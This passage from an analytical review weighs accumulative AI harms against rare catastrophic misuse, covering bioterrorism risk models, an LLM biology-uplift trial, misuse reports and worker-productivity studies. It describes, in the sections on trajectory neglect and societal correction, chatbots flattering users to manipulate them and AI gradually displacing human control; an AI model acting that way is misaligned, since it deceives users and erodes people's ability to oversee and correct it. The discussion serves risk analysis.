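Li and colleagues explain more broadly why such harms escape notice. They argue that safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use. They call this "trajectory neglect". They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and plausible, but together the replies might make it harder for that person to consider other explanations for the quarrel.

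Small harms are neglected partly because they are hard to notice. A reviewer can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a slow loss of independent judgement leaves no equivalent record. The cause is also harder to establish. If someone grows lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the loneliness, or the person may be using it because they are lonely. Small harms are also hard to measure, since researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. An average can hide a group that is suffering, while checking many groups can produce false alarms.

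Counting bad replies would miss some of the harm. Li and colleagues point out that personal details shared in separate conversations can reveal much more once a system combines them, and that a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the system. The order of events also matters, and a later reply may correct an earlier mistake.

These are good reasons to run longer studies, but they explain only why evidence might be missing and can't replace it. Li and colleagues are right that a risk may exist even if it is hard to detect, but the difficulty of detecting it doesn't show that it exists. They accept that repeated use can help people and that researchers must name a specific bad outcome before calling a change harmful. They also propose a loop in which a chatbot's flattery encourages users to disclose more and the disclosures make them easier to manipulate, but they say that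 existing studies don't establish the complete loop.

### Whether societies would correct course

People usually notice when their lives get worse, and they often do something about it. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave this out, describing feedback loops that only make matters worse while the public looks on. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the European Union and China to follow different paths instead of ending in the same worldwide loss of human influence, because the EU has strong employment protections and China tightly controls its companies.

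Kasirzadeh does address resistance in one of her examples, where citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the usual means of correction work because people are needed. A strike has little force against an employer that can replace the strikers with AI. A government with AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. A country that kept people in charge at some economic cost could fall behind one that didn't, which would weaken the protection that differences between countries seem to offer.

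Jedlička's examples fit this answer fairly well, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But Kulveit and colleagues also believe that people can still intervene, and workers and voters have a lot of leverage today. The disagreement is mainly about whether people will use that leverage before they lose it. They will have decades to do so if AI spreads through institutions as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but would have much less time if most office work were automated quickly.

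Resistance to AI also carries risks. Jedlička expects that conflict could arise between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out to it, and that fear of advanced AI might disrupt societies before the technology does. This makes it less likely that people will gradually lose power without resisting, but it could cause serious harm through violence.

### What evidence would settle it

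Researchers have some evidence for individual causal steps. Bales draws on historical work that connects inequality with political instability. Li and colleagues cite a study of social networks in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again, so at least one small feedback loop of this kind exists. Oil states are weaker evidence because they differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although its government still taxes its citizens' work.

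Nobody has shown every step by which small harms would lead to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and says that researchers still need to build simulations of how the harms interact. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. That figure is the kind of personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to rely on.

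Without thresholds, the theory could fit any outcome, since a calm decade might only mean that the harms were still building up. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, including labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. A fall in labour's share wouldn't be enough on its own to confirm the theory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, which is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back.

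The view would therefore be weaker if voters in a country where AI did most of the work could still remove the government and change its policies. It would also be weaker if companies and ministries took back decisions they had handed to AI when they disliked the results, or if societies kept recovering from shocks as quickly as before, even as AI use grew. The opposite findings, especially slower recovery after similar shocks, would suggest that feedback was strengthening.

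Proponents of this view claim less than their scenarios might suggest. Bales compares the polycrisis model to NASA's studies of how a mission could fail, which examine plausible failures without predicting them. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one and wants researchers to give both equal attention. Li and colleagues argue only that harms that are harder to see shouldn't receive less serious attention for that reason. They do not rank all accumulative risks above existential threats or assume that the two are equally severe.

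These arguments justify studying how everyday harms interact, but they don't show that those harms should take priority over engineered epidemics or attacks on infrastructure. They do give people who prioritize those threats a reason to care about everyday harms, since an epidemic would kill more people in a country where the public no longer believed its health officials.

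## The view that rare, severe misuse should come first

Some researchers and officials want safety teams to guard first against the very few people who want to use AI to kill. They argue that one engineered epidemic could do more harm than many years of fraud and bad chatbot advice, and that societies would have much more trouble preventing or correcting this kind of harm than the everyday kind.

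### Why severe misuse is hard to correct

Most everyday harms are limited in size. A swindler can take no more than the victim owns, and bad medical advice mostly harms the person who follows it. With a contagious pathogen, each infected person can infect others, so the only certain limit on the harm is the number of people alive.

The damage is also harder to undo. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, but nobody can compensate people who have been killed. Some decisions made before an attack are irreversible too. A developer that finds a flaw in a chatbot running on its own servers can change the chatbot for everyone at once. But if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), people who have downloaded them can keep using the flawed version.

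Societies usually make technology safer by learning from failures as they happen. Narayanan and Kapoor count on this process and give self-driving cars as one example. It works because each crash does little harm compared with what engineers and regulators learn from it. People would also learn a great deal from an epidemic that killed 10 million, but that first failure would kill as many people as a thousand years of everyday harm at 10,000 deaths a year.

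Many people also work against everyday harms. Banks block suspicious transfers, teachers change their exams, and users stop trusting a chatbot that misleads them. Far fewer organisations can stop someone who is trying to make a pathogen, and the AI developer may be the only one that sees the conversation in which the person asks for help. This part of the case is weaker than the rest, because companies that sell genetic material can check their customers, and hospitals and vaccine makers could still save many lives if a pathogen got out.

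### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows how likely a catastrophe has to be before it outweighs everyday harm. The expected loss from a catastrophe equals the yearly harm from everyday use when its yearly probability is:

> break-even probability = yearly diffuse harm ÷ severity of the event

Suppose AI's everyday harms kill 10,000 people a year, and a possible attack would kill 10 million. Misuse has the larger expected loss if AI raises the yearly chance of the attack by more than 0.1 percentage points (10,000 divided by 10 million). A yearly chance of 0.1% adds up to about 3% over thirty years, so the attack could outweigh everyday harm and still probably not happen during an official's career.

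With everyday harm fixed at 10,000 deaths a year, the break-even point falls as the event gets worse:

| Deaths in the event | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% |
| 8 billion (everyone) | about 1 in 800,000 |

Both sides of the comparison should include only what AI adds. If the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people would be 0.15% without AI and is 0.2% with it, AI adds 0.05 percentage points. That is below the break-even point, although the total chance is above it. The result also depends on the number of deaths from everyday harms, which nobody knows well. If everyday harms killed 100,000 people a year, every break-even probability in the table would be ten times higher, and an attack that killed 100,000 people would have to happen every year to cause as many deaths.

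### Heavy tails and a reassuring record

Averaging the harm from past attacks is a poor way to estimate the danger when harm is heavy-tailed. One attack can easily kill a hundred times as many people as another, whereas human height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times taller than average.

A Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe such harm. It gives the chance that an event exceeds a certain size:

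> chance that an event exceeds x = (smallest size ÷ x)^a

The exponent a controls how quickly large events become rare. With an exponent of 1.2, about 6% of events are more than ten times the smallest size. The same exponent determines how much of the total harm comes from the largest events:

> share of harm from the largest fraction q = q^((a − 1) ÷ a)

For the largest 1% of events, q is 0.01, so their share is 0.01 to the power of one sixth, or about 46%. With an exponent of 3, their share would be less than 5%.

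Suppose the smallest attack in such a distribution kills 50 people. The average attack then kills 300, but half of all attacks kill fewer than 90, and one in a hundred kills more than about 2,300. An analyst with records of 20 attacks has an 82% chance of seeing none of the deadliest 1%. In that case, the expected average of the recorded attacks is about 160 deaths, a little over half the true figure. In the other 18% of cases, the recorded average will often be too high. The analyst is therefore more likely to underestimate the average than to overestimate it, even without making any mistakes.

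The exponent of 1.2 is only an illustration, and a short record can't establish the real one. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, faced this problem with terrorism. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the panel concluded that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not occurred. It then assumed that rare attacks lie on a continuum with more frequent ones, and calculated about a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 somewhere in the world within ten years.

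That assumption is doubtful for engineered epidemics. In the example, only about one attack in 145,000 would kill more than a million people. Bombings don't spread from person to person, so a curve fitted to them gives little information about a weapon that does. Heavy tails explain why a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, but they don't show that an epidemic is likely.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think analysts of advanced AI have a more basic problem than missing probabilities, which is that nobody has listed the possible catastrophes. They propose that analysts systematically write and refine scenarios of such catastrophes as part of estimating the risk.

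### Biology as the test case

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to quantify the risk of one such scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model begins with the number of people who have relevant training, then estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many would get past the police and other defences, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

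Righetti asked what would happen if future AI systems enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the number of people able to engineer such a virus and avoid being stopped would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because he thinks the added graduates would be less likely to attempt an attack than people with biology doctorates.

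AI would therefore add 12,000 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the 10,000 everyday deaths in the break-even example. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate prediction records) reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates. Their middle estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it, so AI would add 6,000, fewer than the everyday deaths. The two sets of estimates are close by the standards of this subject, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which danger is greater.

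The ranges are very wide. Righetti's 14,000 is the middle of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. Because that range stretches much further above the middle than below it, the average is well above the middle figure, and roughly three to six times as high if the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve. On that assumption, misuse comes out ahead of the 10,000 everyday deaths in both sets of estimates. But the increase comes from the extreme upper end of the range, where the estimates are least reliable.

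Righetti's scenario is about future systems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested existing ones in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

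The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main test covered three tasks that stand in for the central steps of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore gave no significant gain on the main test. The researchers did find signs of help with parts of the work:

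- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

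The trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main test, the data were compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, about 17% of people would have succeeded with AI, compared with 6.6% without it, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. Righetti's scenario assumes a gain of 10 points, although for science graduates and a different virus.

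The trial could understate how useful AI is to an attacker for two reasons. It used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Its participants were novices, who often failed to get good answers from the models or to notice wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, who can judge a suggestion before acting on it. They warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

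Other features of the study could make AI look more useful than it would be in a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants work on each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment, connect the steps and avoid attracting attention.

AI may help trained people more, but there are far fewer of them. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million with science or engineering degrees. In his scenario, AI raises the share who could make a virus from 20% to 40% in the first group, adding 30,000 people, and from 1% to 11% in the second, adding two million. The second group accounts for most of the extra danger, even though he thinks each of its members is less likely to attempt an attack. A trial of novices is therefore directly relevant to the risk, and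 a repeat with current models would be more informative than the 2025 result.

### What people have tried

Records of real misuse show whether anyone wants this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of the seven categories, which also include fraud and cyberattacks. Only one case, in which someone illicitly copied a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest model families, Fable and Mythos.

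David Stiefel directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. In the organisation's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he discusses the biological cases, in which researchers had tried to use the models for work that could help or harm. He concludes that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI, and he is encouraged that Anthropic detected and stopped the activity.

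For biology, that conclusion is a little too strong. The same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic says the two purposes are often hard to tell apart. The cases show that people seek sensitive biological help, but not that any of them planned an attack. They are also weak evidence of how common such requests are, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and could report only those it had detected.

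### Predictions about the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to find the causes. In October 2026 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and several co-authors did this for AI-assisted terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They report that AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern. They ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, describe two hypothetical attacks, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

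In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said he expects the danger to come mainly from biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, since these are what companies and governments test for. He also expects attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

The prediction about models is useful because it names something a government could check after an attack, but it would be hard to prove wrong. The only leading models it excludes are closed ones with good safeguards, and after a successful attack investigators would be tempted to call any safeguards poor. The test would be stronger if someone rated each company's safeguards before an attack. A decade without an attack would neither confirm nor refute predictions about how the first one happens.

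The pre-mortem defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that resemble those in some AI laws. The death threshold is far below the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues require for a catastrophe. It would take 200 attacks a year, each killing 50 people, to match 10,000 everyday deaths a year. The first major AI-enabled attack could therefore be terrible and still leave everyday harm larger. It would matter to the argument mostly as evidence about the chance of much deadlier attacks. Casper hopes that if the pre-mortem fails to prevent the first attack, it will at least help people prevent a second or third.

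### The dispute over small probabilities

Critics object that anyone can justify anything by multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous harm. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In it, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value even if the promise has only a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, yet almost everyone thinks you should keep the wallet.

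The break-even calculation limits this problem, because an attack can't kill more people than exist. No attack can outweigh 10,000 everyday deaths a year if AI adds less than about 1 in 800,000 to its yearly probability. The disputed estimates for biology are between 0.1% and a few per cent, and people routinely insure against risks in that range. The limit disappears if the calculation also includes everyone who might have lived in the future. Almost any probability can then be large enough to outweigh the everyday deaths, and the critics' objection has much more force.

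Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that nobody has a sound basis for even the moderate estimates. Righetti partly agrees, warning that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and that people still dispute whether risk estimates suit terrorism at all. He defends using numbers because they show where experts disagree. Someone who rejects his result can point to the step they doubt, such as how many people would attempt an attack, and change it.

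Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem either, because an official who spends nothing on preventing engineered epidemics is acting as if the chance were negligible. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Such prices would still be judgements, but many people would examine them, and careless firms would lose money.

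The estimates are still imprecise. An official could reasonably conclude from them that engineered epidemics deserve serious attention, but not that epidemics outrank everyday harm when the two expected losses are within a factor of ten of each other, as in Righetti's figures.

### Materials, skill and the absence of an attack

A more practical objection is that terrorists lack materials and skill more than they lack information. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the think tank CSIS (2026) expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It lists propaganda and recruitment, which don't require a laboratory, among the most important uses. The laboratory trial partly supports this objection, since nearly all participants failed to complete the main test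 even with a laboratory, materials and eight weeks.

Recent evidence that AI can help terrorists mostly concerns planning. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, from four leading chatbots. Juelich, a co-author of the pre-mortem, also interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said the group had been using AI for years. A viable plan is a long way from a working weapon, and the investigators' result doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could find online.

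The objection is weaker if AI can teach the missing skill. Righetti distinguishes coaching in the laboratory, including help with failed experiments, from supplying facts, and Hong and colleagues tested the coaching. Their AI group got further through most of the steps, though few people finished. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk (2026)* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. Righetti's estimate already accounts for attempts being rare, since he assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million would try each year. Restricting materials is still the better way to stop an attacker, because coaching can't replace materials that a supplier refuses to provide.

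An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. Conventional attacks are much more likely, and companies may be able to reduce AI help with them more easily. In deaths alone, though, it would take 20,000 attacks that each killed 50 people to equal one epidemic that killed a million.

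The remaining objection is that no AI-assisted epidemic has happened. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the record covers about four years. If the chance of an epidemic had been 1% in each of those years, there would still have been a 96% chance of seeing none, and at 0.1% a year, a 99.6% chance. Four years without an epidemic rules out a yearly chance of 50% fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the danger exceeds everyday harm or is close to zero. Models were also weaker for most of that period than they are now.

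Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that dramatic stories about technology helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that warnings of an AI catastrophe repeat the mistake. This history is a reason to be careful about which catastrophes to prepare for, but 9/11 was itself a rare and severe attack, so it is poor evidence for ignoring such attacks altogether. How much is wasted by preparing for the wrong catastrophe also depends on the defence. Money spent making a chatbot refuse questions about pathogens is wasted if no attacker ever asks, while better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would also save lives in a natural epidemic.

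## What AI assistance does to the output of individual workers

The total benefit of everyday AI use depends on how much AI helps each person. If chatbots only make office workers feel faster, the total could be zero or negative, however many people use them. Since the first chatbots spread, researchers have studied whether the gains are real, and their answers have changed as the tools improved.

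### The early experiments

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Customer satisfaction hardly changed on average, so the agents didn't gain speed by giving worse service.

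Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little. One explanation is that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later customer service experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can also disrupt top performers' work.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. That group took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated its work about 18% higher.

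Early trials with programmers also found gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible, with or without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

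These experiments show that AI can speed up well-defined tasks. But the researchers chose the writing and programming tasks, and writing a web server is close to ideal for a language model because many programmers have published code for one. Most people's jobs also include tasks that are harder to describe to a chatbot.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Sceptics' best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

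AI increased the time the developers took to complete tasks by 19%. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

With so few developers, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. But even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers overestimated how much AI sped them up by more than 20 percentage points.

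METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. The plausible ranges, from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, both include no effect. The earlier slowdown has probably turned into a speedup, but these figures don't show how large it is.

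METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. Since developers expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than measured.

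The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks and large, open-ended ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested METR's explanation on the later data. AI saved about 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up a lot. This supports the explanation, but AI could have doubled developers' speed only if the tasks they held back were very different from the ones they submitted.

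Many technical workers nevertheless report gains of that size. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers or students, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial and the survey covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a reason to doubt the recollections.

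METR had other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those may have been unusually keen on AI. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

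People outside technical jobs report much smaller savings. Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025) quotes a paper by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming in which respondents reported saving 1.4% of total work hours, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

### How a bottleneck limits one job

A worker can save a great deal of time on some tasks and still get through the whole job only slightly faster. A **bottleneck** is a step that AI does not speed up, which limits how much faster the whole process can go. If AI makes a share p of the job s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

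> speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes half of an eight-hour job five times faster, that half shrinks from four hours to 48 minutes. The other half still takes four hours, so the whole job takes 4 hours and 48 minutes, which is about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would only go twice as fast. If the worker has to spend 30 minutes checking the AI's output, the speedup falls from 1.7 to about 1.5.

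This assumes that the worker keeps doing the same mix of tasks. When a task takes less time, people usually do more of it, and METR (2026) shows in a note on task substitution how much the estimated effect of AI then depends on which day's tasks researchers count. METR's example is an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

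In METR's example, an engineer takes one hour to write a document and five hours to write a pull request, so a ten-hour day split evenly between the two produces five documents and one pull request. If AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour and the engineer still splits the day evenly, the engineer produces five documents and five pull requests.

| What researchers compare | Gain from AI |
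|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work (10 hours before, 6 now) | 67% |
| Value of a day's work, under METR's assumption | 124% |
| Time needed for the new day's work (30 hours before, 10 now) | 200% |

METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so additional pull requests add less and less value unless the number of documents also grows. The 67% figure is the 1.7-fold speedup from this formula. The 200% figure overstates the benefit because it includes four pull requests that the engineer wouldn't have thought worth five hours each.

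Studies that cover only the tasks people gave to AI are likely to overstate how much it helps. An analysis of 5,305 records of seven METR employees using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, estimated that it cut the time spent on those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR (2026) treats that as an upper limit on the real gain, because people choose AI for work that suits it and some of the work wouldn't have happened otherwise. METR calls jobs that people take on only because AI has made them easy "Cadillac tasks", and an interactive dashboard that nobody really needs would be one. Epoch AI, another research group, notes the same problem with its own estimates, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

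### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

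The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target after ten months. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

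A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, it had increased by a factor of about 1.5. Output rose further for all developers at around the same time in early 2026, but the researchers can't tell whether better AI models or something else caused this. They conclude that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09.

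The lower figure is less certain than it looks, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive developers may simply use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of using AI at 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

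The target also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The developers therefore probably did produce more code, although none of these checks measures what the code was worth.

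AI helped much more with new code than with old. Output rose by 44% in repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers who knew a mature project well had little to gain from a tool without that knowledge.

The evidence on which workers benefit most is mixed. In customer support, the least skilled workers gained the most, but He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. A separate study of programmers estimated a productivity gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, and Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that this gain came entirely from experienced programmers. Programmers need experience to notice when suggested code is wrong, whereas support agents can often send a suggested reply unchanged.

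The company's reviewers became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

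The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It doesn't rule out a slower one, since developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault. Code that works but is hard to understand may cause trouble years later, when somebody needs to change it.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, so most companies should expect a smaller gain. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, and its spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

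### From writing code to software that people use

Merged code still isn't a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people had such tools, and compared the two at each stage of production.

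The effect on commits, the small saved changes that make up a programmer's daily work, grew with each generation of tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
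|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

AI appears to have transformed these developers' output when it is measured in lines of code, but the number of releases rose by 30%. That is still a large gain for a few years of a new technology.

Some developers may have started using an agent because they were about to begin a busy project, which could bias the results. To reduce this bias, the researchers matched developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also found no sign that adopters' output was growing faster before they adopted an agent. Even if some bias remains, it doesn't obviously explain why the gain shrinks so much between a commit and a release.

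Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to people, who still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, at 0.25, which is low. Suppose a stage of production depends equally on code from AI and on human effort, with that elasticity. Doubling the code would raise the stage's output by about 21%, and unlimited code by only 26%.

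Demirer and colleagues then studied whether people used the extra software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. They found that the number of new apps had risen moderately since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and more apps failed to reach a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

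The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which is a large gap. A clerk who has an AI write a small program to sort invoices may save hours every week, but the program would never appear in an app store. The results are therefore good evidence that commit counts exaggerate the benefit, but weaker evidence that the benefit is small.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that bottlenecks are looser than this. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers there used to spend half their time coding. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, they could use at most twice as much of it, by giving up coding and doubling the other work. They wrote eight times as much, so the extra code must have been of some use to them. Standard economic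 models then imply that coding agents have multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.8, and Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

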